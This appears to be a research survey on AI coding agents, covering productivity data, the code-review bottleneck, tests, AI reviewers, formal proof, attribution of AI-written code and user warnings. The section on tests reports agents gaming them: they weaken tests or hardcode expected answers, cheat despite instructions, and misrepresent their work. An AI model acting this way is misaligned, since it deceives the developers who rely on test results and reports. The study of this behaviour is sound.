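| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding the columns shows that a developer who uses all three kinds of tool changes about 17 times as many lines as before and publishes about 1.3 times as many releases.

Lines of code exaggerate the gain, since agents tend to write wordy code. Releases may understate it, because a release with twenty new features counts the same as one with two. People may also adopt a tool when they are about to get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't involve AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so busyness could explain only a modest part of the 109% increase for agents.

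The data come from public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

More releases haven't led to more use, either. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Faster review would not change this if people don't want the apps.

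### Why eight times the output can give 26% more product

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so buying more taxis without hiring drivers provides no more rides. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which is close to the taxi case and implies that more AI output does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

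A simple version of their formula is

Y = (*a* × A^*r* + (1 − *a*) × H^*r*)^(1/*r*).

Y is the amount of finished product, A is AI output and H is human effort, each measured as a multiple of its level before AI. The weight *a* reflects how much the product depends on AI output. An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent *r* = (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

Suppose both inputs have equal weight, AI output grows eightfold and human effort stays the same. Then A^*r* is 8^−3, or about 0.002, and

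Y = (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 1)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26.

Eight times the AI output gives 26% more product. Unlimited AI output would also give 26%, to the nearest percent, because the first term is already almost zero. If the company also doubles its human effort, Y rises to about 2.5.

Demirer and colleagues apply the formula once for each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, with a fitted weight of 0.75. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the formula gives increases of about 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The fit is good, but they chose both the weight and the elasticity to match the five measured increases.

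The formula fits agents less well, predicting much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than agents working alongside developers produced. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with the later steps. If so, the bottleneck is moving and the gap could narrow.

"Human effort" here covers everything people do after the code is written, including testing, design decisions and preparing a release. The theory behind the formula also assumes that AI output is worthless until a person reviews it, unless AI has taken over the step completely. The estimate can therefore suggest how much is lost when human effort is short, but it can't show that review was necessary.

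### Where the work waits

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides evidence about review itself, using records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. It compares companies that adopted AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. The August version covers 718 companies up to March 2026. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies up to August 2026. The November figures, here and below, come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

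| After a company adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | no significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

A task counts as complete when its code is in use. Chen and Stratton checked whether tasks had become bigger by predicting how long each would take an engineer, and found no sign that they had. The November estimate for completed tasks is higher than the August version's upper bound. Companies may be getting better at turning extra code into finished work, but the sample also changed between versions.

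In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, and the number of comments per change rose by 38.6%. Since there were also 35.7% more pull requests, the total number of comments rose by about 88%. Companies also moved people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

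These results count against Agarwal and colleagues' theory that large amounts of AI-written code lead to shallower reviews. Woodruff had believed much the same but changed his mind after reading the paper. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so he thinks review still works as a safeguard under a heavy load. He cautions that companies that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most, and that a bug report is much less serious than an outage, for which the paper has no data.

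A longer wait for review can leave total output unchanged. If 130 changes arrive each week and reviewers approve 130, customers get each feature a few days late, but the company completes as much work as before. Output falls when the queue keeps growing, or when reviewers send back or abandon a larger share of the changes. Chen and Stratton report in their August version that a larger share of changes needed revision, which fits the second case. Jellyfish, writing about an early version of the paper, offers other explanations for the missing output. Engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough testing and old problems in the code, and cautious companies may keep AI away from their most valuable features.

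Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data, and new employees take time to learn it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the years to 2031, software output rises 57.8% and then levels off if review stays at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. These figures depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, but a company that doubts the exact numbers could still see a reason to cut review short.

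Developers report the same pressure. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. Only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and people who care about review were probably more likely to answer it.

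Some code is delayed before any person looks at it. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed 28 million runs. The number of runs rose 59%, but the median team's runs on its main shared code fell 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and faster human review would not fix the builds that failed.

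### The case for not reading the code

A few developers have mostly stopped reviewing the code their AI agents write. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, watches his agents' output go by and sometimes looks at key parts, but Osmani quotes him as saying "most code I don't read". Lopopolo's team at OpenAI also made human review optional.

There is a serious argument for spending reviewers' time on tests instead. Reviewers in experiments miss about half of the defects, and a review covers only one change, whereas a test runs again on every later change. Suppose agents change the checkout company's payment code 50 times a year, and a payments specialist spends three hours reading each change, or 150 hours in total. She could instead spend three hours writing a test that fails whenever one order leads to two charges, and the other 147 writing tests for other faults.

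Developers also rely on a lot of code they have never read. They use libraries that strangers wrote, and compilers that translate source code into processor instructions that they don't read. They trust both because of testing and long use. If having people read code keeps a company's output far below what its agents could deliver, that reading has to prevent a lot of harm to be worth it.

The comparison with compilers is the weak part of this argument. A programming language has exact rules, so compiler developers know what correct output is, and thousands of users would run into a serious fault. An agent works from a request that may be vague, and its code often runs in only one company. The argument about the specialist's time is much stronger. It depends on whether an hour spent on tests prevents more harm than an hour of reading. A team could measure this by planting errors and seeing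 which method finds more.

The answer will differ between teams. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can throw away a bad version and lose little. The older application has customers, and probably unwritten rules that nobody would think to test. Osmani also warns that apparent gains in speed vanish without strong tests.

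*The Final Bottleneck* objects that something is very wrong when people no longer know what is in their own software. It also notes that OpenClaw had more than 2,500 outstanding pull requests. Its founder did not read most code, but this had evidently not cleared the backlog.

### Tests

A test runs the program on a particular case and compares the result with the expected one. It does not show how the program behaves in cases nobody included, such as the lost reply in the payment example.

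Teams can measure how weak their tests are by breaking the code on purpose, a technique called mutation testing. A tool makes a small change, such as allowing four attempts where the code allows three, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they don't check that behaviour. If the tests fail for 150 out of 200 such changes, the other 50 point to possible gaps in the tests, although some may be harmless changes that no test should reject.

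A test can also check a rule instead of a single case. For the checkout, the rule might be that the bank never takes more than the price of the order. A program then generates thousands of random orders, with refusals, refunds and delays at random points, and checks the rule each time. This could reveal the double charge even if nobody predicted it. But the test uses a simulated bank, and it will miss the fault unless someone knows that replies can get lost and makes the simulated bank lose some.

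Passing even a good set of tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the task is difficult than when it is easy. Suppose the tests pass every correct version of a program and catch 90% of faulty ones, and an agent submits new versions until one passes.

| Share of the agent's attempts that are faulty | Share of passing versions that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) = 1% |
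| 50% | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9% |
| 90% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) = 47% |

On the hardest task, a pass is little better than a coin toss, even though the tests are the same.

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to write correct code. It may instead pass the tests without doing the work, by weakening a test or writing code that recognises the test's card number and returns the expected answer. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment in which four models had to complete a simple sorting task under 24 different kinds of pressure. When the task was impossible, agents often cheated to pass the tests, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Some acknowledged in writing that their approach was dishonest. The models are now old, and few real tasks are impossible, but an agent faces much the same situation when a task is beyond its ability.

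Newer models still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. Even if an agent cheated on only 2% of its tasks, a team that gave it 100 tasks a week would get about two false passes weekly, and the test results wouldn't show which passes were false.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information that it wouldn't have in the real setting, possibly without breaking any instruction. NIST (2025) argues that a test's validity depends on whether the solution defeats the test designers' purpose, regardless of the model's intent. For example, if an agent finds a finished repair somewhere, the test doesn't show whether it can repair the fault itself.

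Storing some tests where the agent can't read or change them prevents the simplest tricks. Reading the agent's reasoning is a less reliable check. *Why Do Models Task Game?* reports that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and a typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done."

### AI reviewers

A second model can read every change within minutes and comment on things that tests don't check, such as a confusing design. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

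In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4 pointed out 42% of the planted flaws, while developers working without it found a median of 50%. Current AI reviewers are very likely better than GPT-4, and they wouldn't have to be much better to match those developers.

False alarms are harder to judge from published figures. CodeRabbit's counts of issues, for example, don't separate real defects from false flags.

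Adding more AI reviewers catches more defects but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a company runs five reviewers that look for different kinds of problems, and each wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. If their mistakes are independent, 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, of sound changes will get at least one false flag. These flags waste the time of anyone who reads them, and a coding agent that responds to them by itself may change code that was already working.

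Whether a second reviewer catches what the first one missed depends on how similar their mistakes are. If each misses a share *m* of the defects, and the correlation between their misses is *k*, then both miss

*m*² + *k* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If each reviewer misses 40% of defects (*m* = 40%), two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will together miss 16%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 28%. At a correlation of 1 they miss 40%, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

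When a model reviews its own work, the errors in the review are probably highly correlated with the errors in the work. Both draw on the same training text, so anything the model learned wrongly about how a library behaves will affect both its code and its review. Kelly and colleagues also found that a model often gets the same question wrong every time, so a second attempt wouldn't reveal the error. The reviewer may also read the author's description of the code, such as "safe to call repeatedly", and look for evidence that supports it.

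Using a reviewing model from another company should reduce the overlap in training, but both models may still lack the same facts. If the request is only to retry "failed" payments, any reviewing model has to guess what counts as failed. The checkout company could fix this by giving the reviewer a written rule about lost replies, but a person has to supply that rule because it comes from knowing how banks behave.

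So far, AI reviewers don't seem to have removed the bottleneck. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of companies had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. Neither result proves the tools are useless, because the teams with the longest queues have the most reason to adopt them, which could hide a benefit. People who still read everything after the AI finishes also can't save much time.

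Developers in Murphy-Hill's study found other measures more useful. They wanted their organisations to give review enough time and people, authors to check more of their work before requesting review, and reviewers to concentrate on what matters most. Human work was shifting towards the design and purpose of a change. AI made this shift necessary by producing so much code, but also made it harder, partly because some authors didn't take responsibility for what they submitted.

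### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case, while a test checks only some. To use a proof, someone first writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a derivation, a chain of small logical steps from the code to that statement. A fairly simple program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it.

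The proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a model can write it and nobody needs to trust the model or read its work. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof, however confident the model sounds.

For a long time, the obstacle to proving code correct was the labor it took. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years and was finished in 2009. Models can now write long proofs that a computer can check, so proving code with a clear specification should take much less human labor.

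The checker can't tell whether the statement says what the company meant. For the payment function, an agent might prove the following:

1. **"The function sends at most three requests."** This is true of the faulty function, which sends up to three and may charge the customer for each of them.
2. **"No order leads to more than one charge."** This rules out the double charge, but a function that never charges anyone also satisfies it.
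3. **"No order leads to more than one charge, and if the bank approves a request, the shop marks the order as paid."** This is closer. But if the reply to an approved request gets lost, the shop can't know that the bank approved it. The statement has to say what should happen then.

Even the third statement relies on an assumption about something outside the program. The corrected function sends the same identifier with every attempt, and the proof assumes that the payment provider ignores repeats. If the provider keeps identifiers for only 24 hours and the function makes its last attempt after 30 hours, the customer pays twice, even though every step of the proof is valid.

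A specification is usually much shorter than the code, so several people have time to study it, but it can still be hard to check. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were small specifications, and programmers missed about half of the wrong ones. In their hardest case, the list that kept its duplicates, the assertion looked like the requirement but left part of it out, as the first payment statement did.

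Working through examples helps with this. The specialist can take a specific history, such as "the bank charges the card, the reply gets lost, the function tries again", and check whether the statement allows it. She can also check whether a program that does nothing would satisfy the statement. A model could produce hundreds of such histories, but she would have to decide which ones the company wants to forbid.

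Many things that reviewers look for can't be stated exactly enough to prove, such as whether an error message is helpful or whether the next engineer will understand the code. The strictest form of proof suits parts of the software such as payments, access rights and data storage, where the company knows exactly what must never happen.

### What people still have to do

Every arrangement leaves people some of the checking, but the amount grows with different things.

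| What decides whether code is merged | What people have to do | What makes the work grow |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer | Read each change and judge it | The number of changes |
| Tests | Choose the cases and rules, find gaps in them, keep some tests away from the agent | The number of requirements |
| An AI reviewer | Write down what it can't know, read a sample of its approvals, count its misses and false alarms | The number of requirements, and how large a sample the company wants |
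| A formal proof | Check the specification and the assumptions behind it | The number of requirements and outside services |

This difference could raise the ceiling in the formula. If the requirements for payments change five times a year and agents change the code 50 times, a specialist who spends three hours on each requirement change works 15 hours, instead of the 150 she would need to review every code change. She might reasonably spend ten hours on each requirement change and still work only 50. But the saving depends on knowing when a requirement has changed. For example, the payment provider could shorten the life of its identifiers without anyone touching the company's code.

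A company can also combine the methods. The checkout company might require a proof that no order leads to two charges, run tests against a simulated bank that loses replies, and let an AI reviewer comment on everything else. The specialist would then read only the specification and any changes to it. For the help page, tests and an AI reviewer would be enough.

People also have to decide what to build, and under any of these arrangements someone has to deal with the failures that get through. Dealing with failures may get harder if engineers stop reading code, because reviewers now know most of the code they review partly from having read it. A company whose engineers stop reading can keep releasing software for a long time before an outage that no test explains, and then it has to find someone who understands the code well enough to repair it. Woodruff reports that one engineer whom Chen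 and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes. The engineer's company responded by requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code.

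## How is the origin of AI-written code recorded?

A company that wants a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code has to know which code AI wrote. Usually the only record is a line in the commit message, which a developer can add, change or leave out.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose that in two years the payment function starts charging some customers twice. An engineer who never met its developers could use five pieces of information.

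| The record holds | The engineer can |
|---|---|
| The model and its version | Look for the same fault in other code from that model |
| The prompt, and the files and instructions the agent had read | Check whether the request left out what counts as a failed payment |
| The lines the agent generated | Tell which choices may not have been anyone's decision |
| The people who edited those lines | Ask them why |
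| The people who approved the change, and the version they saw | Find out whether anyone reviewed the faulty version |

The prompt is the hardest of these to keep. A long session with an agent can fill hundreds of pages and may contain passwords or customers' details. The engineer can't rely on running the prompt again, because the model may give a different answer each time or its developer may have withdrawn it. Gilbert (2025) proposed a "Generated-by" line for the Linux kernel in *submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag*, and wanted the prompt in the commit message only where possible.

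### A sample commit message

This invented message describes the repair to the payment function.

```
Use one identifier for every attempt at a payment

When the bank's reply got lost, the retry counted as a new purchase and could charge the customer twice. This change creates the identifier once per payment and sends it with each attempt. It has not been tested with bank transfers.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2
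Reviewed-by: Dana Ortiz <dana@checkout.example>
Signed-off-by: Lee Park <lee@checkout.example>
```

The last three lines are trailers, labelled lines that software can search for. The "Assisted-by" line gives the agent's name and then the model's version, in the format that Linux used until mid-2026. By signing off, Park certifies having the right to submit the code.

A later maintainer can learn from this message that an agent was involved, who reviewed the change and who is responsible for it. The warning about bank transfers is in the message only because Park wrote it. The maintainer can't tell which lines the agent wrote, what Park asked for, or how closely Ortiz read the result. "Assisted" could mean anything from correcting a comment to writing the whole repair.

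*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), a study of student projects, distinguishes naming an AI tool from crediting it with a particular piece of work, such as the code that runs a motor. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, has set up his agent to add some of that detail. One of his commits includes the line "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

### Five ways to keep a record

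**Attribution lines** are trailers like the one above, which developers type themselves or edit from a tool's suggestion. The Linux kernel, the data-streaming project Kafka and the file-sharing project Nextcloud use them. Git, the system that stores the commits, does not check whether the lines are true. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) therefore treats each one as a declaration, not proof of authorship.

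Many coding agents write their own commit messages and can add a mark to show it. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an agent may list itself as a co-author or, less often, as the commit's main author, or it may add a "Generated by" line. These marks depend on settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its mark with any text and Cursor lets them turn its mark off. It also reports that Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed its default for listing Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. Such a change can raise or lower the number of marked commits even if developers use AI as much as before.

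**Line-level tracing** records which lines an AI wrote. Git can show which commit last changed each line, but a trailer applies to the whole commit, so it can't identify the AI's lines within it. With a tracing tool, the agent reports each block of lines as it writes them, and the tool removes from the record any that a person later rewrites. Git AI, an open-source tool, keeps these records in Git "notes", which are attached to commits but stored separately. Git doesn't share notes by default, so a colleague who copies the project may get the code without the records.

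A build service, which turns source code into a finished program, can sign a statement that contains a fingerprint of the program and identifies the commit it came from. The package registries npm and PyPI publish these statements, so anyone who downloads a package can check that nobody has swapped the file. But the statements trace a program back only as far as the commit. If Park had left out the "Assisted-by" line, the signed statement would correctly identify a commit with no sign of AI.

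**Software inventories.** A software bill of materials lists a product's components, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have entries for AI models. Suppliers give these lists to customers, who use them to find products with a faulty part. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend inventories and signed files as defences against tampering, not as records of authorship. If the checkout uses a model to detect fraud, that model belongs in the inventory. But most inventories would leave out the agent that wrote the retry function, because it isn't part of the product.

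Each record can be lost in ordinary work. Squashing, which combines several commits into one, is a common last step before a merge.

| | Someone copies the code elsewhere | Someone squashes the commits | Someone edits the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution line or automatic mark | Stays behind in the old project | Disappears, or covers the whole combined change | Stays in the history, but Git now links the edited lines to a newer commit |
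| Line-level trace | Stays behind unless the tool recognises the text | Survives only if the tool moves it to the new commit | The tool must decide when a line stops being the agent's |
| Signed build record | Covers only the original program | No effect on programs already built | The next build needs a new record |
| Inventory | Someone must add the component to the new list | No effect | Goes out of date if the components change |

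If an agent made three of ten commits and a developer squashes all ten into one, the resulting commit either has an AI mark that also covers the seven human commits or has no AI mark.

### What open-source projects require

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions. They found 245 by searching the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Most (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, while 48.8% require disclosure and 43.4% make the contributor responsible for the result. The percentages exclude roughly seven in eight of the popular projects, because the search found no policy for them.

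The table gives examples as of August 2026. NetBSD's rule comes from the It's FOSS article *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), and the others come from Hora and colleagues and the projects' own documents.

| Project | AI-written code | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Accepted | Contributors disclose AI use, review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility |
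| Deno, which runs JavaScript programs | Accepted | Contributors disclose AI use in the pull request; maintainers reject changes they suspect of hiding it |
| Python | Accepted | Disclosure is welcome but optional |
| Rust Analyzer, a coding tool | Accepted | A person must understand the work, and autonomous agents may not open pull requests |
| Requests, a Python library | Accepted | Contributors remove AI co-author lines and take ownership of every line |
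| NetBSD, an operating system | Needs written approval | Maintainers presume that the code is legally "tainted" |
| Zig, a programming language | Refused | |
| yt-dlp, a video downloader | Refused | |

Projects that require disclosure differ on its form. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" line and forbids "Co-authored-by", which some agents add by default, while Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By".

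Projects also disagree about how much AI use is worth mentioning. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) criticises undefined words such as "significant". The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also uses a vague phrase, "a meaningful amount of content", but gives examples, such as a function that a chatbot wrote to sort a list. The Godot game engine project presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial unless someone shows otherwise, although an earlier example showed that even a one-line change can be risky.

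PicoClaw, an AI assistant project, asks contributors to label their code "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" or "mostly human-written". This gives reviewers more information than a yes or no, though a developer who has rewritten half of an agent's draft may not know which to pick. Kornia, a computer-vision library with similar levels, says the boundary is fuzzy and that it won't punish people over it.

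### Why Linux stopped asking for the model's name

Linux developers argued for a year about disclosing AI use. In 2025, according to LWN, a Linux news site, a maintainer was surprised to learn that he had accepted an LLM-generated patch. The developers then adopted the "Assisted-by" line with Linux 7.0. In July, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed cutting it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and said most people outside the core group didn't disclose their AI use anyway.

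Jonathan Corbet (2026), replying to Brauner, recalled two reasons for recording which model was used. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to tend to introduce a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet couldn't say whether the record would ever prove useful for either purpose.

Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement because the data was incomplete and nobody had a clear plan for it. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the kernel's senior maintainers, wanted to keep the line because he uses it to decide how to review a patch, but he didn't mind what it contained. Theodore Ts'o, in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), added that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret.

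By September, the kernel had dropped the requirement to name the model, according to Hora and colleagues. The change keeps what Kroah-Hartman wanted but gives up both uses that Corbet remembered. A company that pays for its agents has less reason to worry about advertising and could sensibly keep recording the model's name.

### The reasons for each kind of rule

Disclosure mainly helps reviewers, who can check more carefully any code that its submitter may not fully understand, although it is uncertain whether they then find more defects, as an earlier section explained. Disclosure may also help if a model has reproduced someone else's code from its training data almost word for word. But only honest contributors comply, and if reviewers treat disclosed code more harshly, contributors who say nothing do better than those who disclose.

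Reviewers can apply a rule that someone must understand the change without knowing who used AI, because they can ask any contributor why the identifier is outside the loop. The answer is informative only if it comes from the contributor, which may be one reason 27.8% of the policies forbid AI in discussions and comments, nearly twice the share that forbid it in code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from signing off because only a person can legally certify the right to submit code. It also requires an assistant that fixes a bug to state explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix.

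Projects that refuse AI-written code avoid the licensing question. NetBSD presumes such code is tainted because nobody can be sure which licensed code the AI drew on. Some developers also object on ethical grounds, and one participant in the Linux debate argued that no use of generative AI is ethical.

Refusing AI-written code also saves time for maintainers, many of them volunteers, because they don't have to debate its quality. PocketBase, a small database project, went further and temporarily closed pull requests to everyone except existing collaborators, blaming "LLM spam". Under either rule, the project loses good contributions as well as bad ones.

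Strict rules can also lead to unfair suspicion. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of an open-source media player who closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The pull request added 8,770 lines across 95 files. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no AI marks, and the available evidence doesn't settle who was right. The maintainer could have avoided the question by rejecting the change as too large to review.

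### Why detection is unreliable

No software reliably recognises AI-written code from its content, though a tool that did would solve much of this problem. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the marks that identified AI agents' work, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test. The best detector flagged about half of these, but only 33% of all the commits it flagged were agents' work.

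In 1,000 commits, that works out as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as an agent's | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| No AI mark | 59 | 882 | 941 |

A project that rejected every flagged commit would reject two apparently human commits for each one by an agent. Some of those 59 commits may be AI-written, because the researchers counted any commit without a mark as human. The detector may therefore be more accurate than it appears, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing who wrote the unmarked code.

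The detectors identified Claude Code commits mostly from the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, while people's had 10. Among commits of similar size from the same project and month, the best detector rated a Claude Code commit as more likely to be AI-written than a human one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A developer could hide most of the evidence by writing a short message. On a sample of the commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did about as well as the simpler detectors.

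Detectors also go out of date. One detector's score for recognising Copilot, on the same scale, fell from 83% to 61% within ten months as fewer of Copilot's commits used its standard message template. When the researchers left Claude Code's commits out of the training data, the detector that had done best overall scored 52% at recognising them, barely better than chance. These tools can help a maintainer choose which commits to examine first, but a flag is too weak as evidence to justify accusing anyone.

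### Why code is hard to watermark

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's developer adds as the model writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half at every step, and the model leans towards green. Anyone with the key can count the green words. If *g* of *T* words are green, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

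Ordinary text should score near zero. In 200 words of watermarked prose, perhaps 150 are green, so *z* is 50 / 7.07, or about 7. Ordinary text would score that high by chance in fewer than one in a trillion passages.

A model has less choice when writing code than prose. It has to use the variable names a developer has already chosen, and a wrong bracket may stop the program from running. Suppose the model has no real choice for 160 of 200 words and symbols. About 80 of those will be green by chance. If it picks green for 30 of the other 40, the total is 110 and *z* is 1.4. About one in eleven unmarked passages would score at least that high. The code would need to be 25 times as long, about 5,000 words and symbols, to give the same confidence as the prose, but many repairs are only a few lines long.

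Favoring green tokens more strongly would make the watermark easier to detect but could make the code worse. The model has the most freedom when choosing names and writing comments, which developers can easily change. They can also avoid the watermark by running a downloadable model without it.

Images and audio are easier to mark than code. A developer can make imperceptible changes to thousands of pixels or small parts of a sound, as Google does with its SynthID watermark, and many such marks survive moderate compression or cropping. Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, attaches a record of how the file was made and edited. Anyone can detect a change to that record, but a screenshot doesn't include it. Some laws require marks on generated content, which a later section covers.

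### How often people disclose, and what happens when they do

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted commits developers disclose, because nobody can count the undisclosed ones. Corbet found 706 commits with an "Assisted-by" line in a test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He took this as a sign that some developers comply with the disclosure rule, though he described it as widely ignored. If developers had used AI for 20% of the commits, for example, they would have disclosed about a quarter of that use.

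Research data also appears to mislabel some AI-written code as human. In AIDev, the public dataset of pull requests, 6,618 were labelled as human. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check that found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of them. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044, or 16%, after finding that ordinary bots or AI agents had made them. Neither check could find AI use that left no trace. In a study described earlier, pull requests with undisclosed agent work outnumbered those that disclosed it.

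Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 commits and found that 29.5% explicitly credited AI with some of the work. He found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so the sample leaves out AI-assisted commits that don't name a tool, and 29.5% isn't an overall disclosure rate. Explicit credit was far more common in commits that mentioned Claude (80.5%) than in those that mentioned Copilot (9.0%). Much of that gap is probably due to marks that some tools add automatically, which disclose AI use without the developer doing anything.

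Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, but the tone of the responses stayed neutral. This reaction was mild, although the sample included only people willing to mention AI. Written policies can be harsher. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, most commonly closing the pull request with little or no review (91), banning the contributor (39) and refusing autonomous agents (26). Most of these measures target careless work rather than disclosure, but contributors who expect maintainers to confuse the two have a reason not to disclose AI use.

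A clear policy may encourage disclosure. Hora and colleagues cite a study in which Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich examined 385 AI policies and found more disclosure and more detailed review discussions after projects adopted them.

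## Does telling users about a model's limits change how they use its output?

Other developers can see an "Assisted-by" line in a commit message, but most people who rely on a model's output see a warning under the chat window, a hedge in the answer or a link instead. In experiments, these messages often change how much people trust an answer, but less often help them reach the right one.

Suppose the developer of the payment function asks a chatbot how long the payment provider stores an identifier, and the chatbot answers "24 hours". Five kinds of message could help the developer judge how far to trust that answer.

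| | Example | What the user learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | "AI can make mistakes." | Any answer may be wrong | With every answer, in the same words |
| Uncertainty in the answer | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 24 hours." | This answer is doubtful | While reading it |
| Confidence figure | "24 hours (60% confident)" | How doubtful it is, if the figure is accurate | While reading it |
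| Citation | A link to the provider's documentation | Where to check | On opening the link |
| System card | The model's error rate on a test of facts | How often the model fails in general | Before choosing a model, for the few who read it |

### Using a model less and using it better

A good warning makes people reject more of a model's wrong answers and still accept the right ones. A warning that made people reject every answer would end overreliance, but it would also make the model useless.

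Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a reminder that began, "Remember to verify this information", and a third saw it with the words where the model's uncertainty was highest highlighted. A fourth group got an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

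| | Took right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder clearly led to better use. With plain advice, people were 1.2 times as likely to take right advice as wrong advice, and the reminder raised this to 1.6. The other two changes made people reject more wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, though that could be chance.

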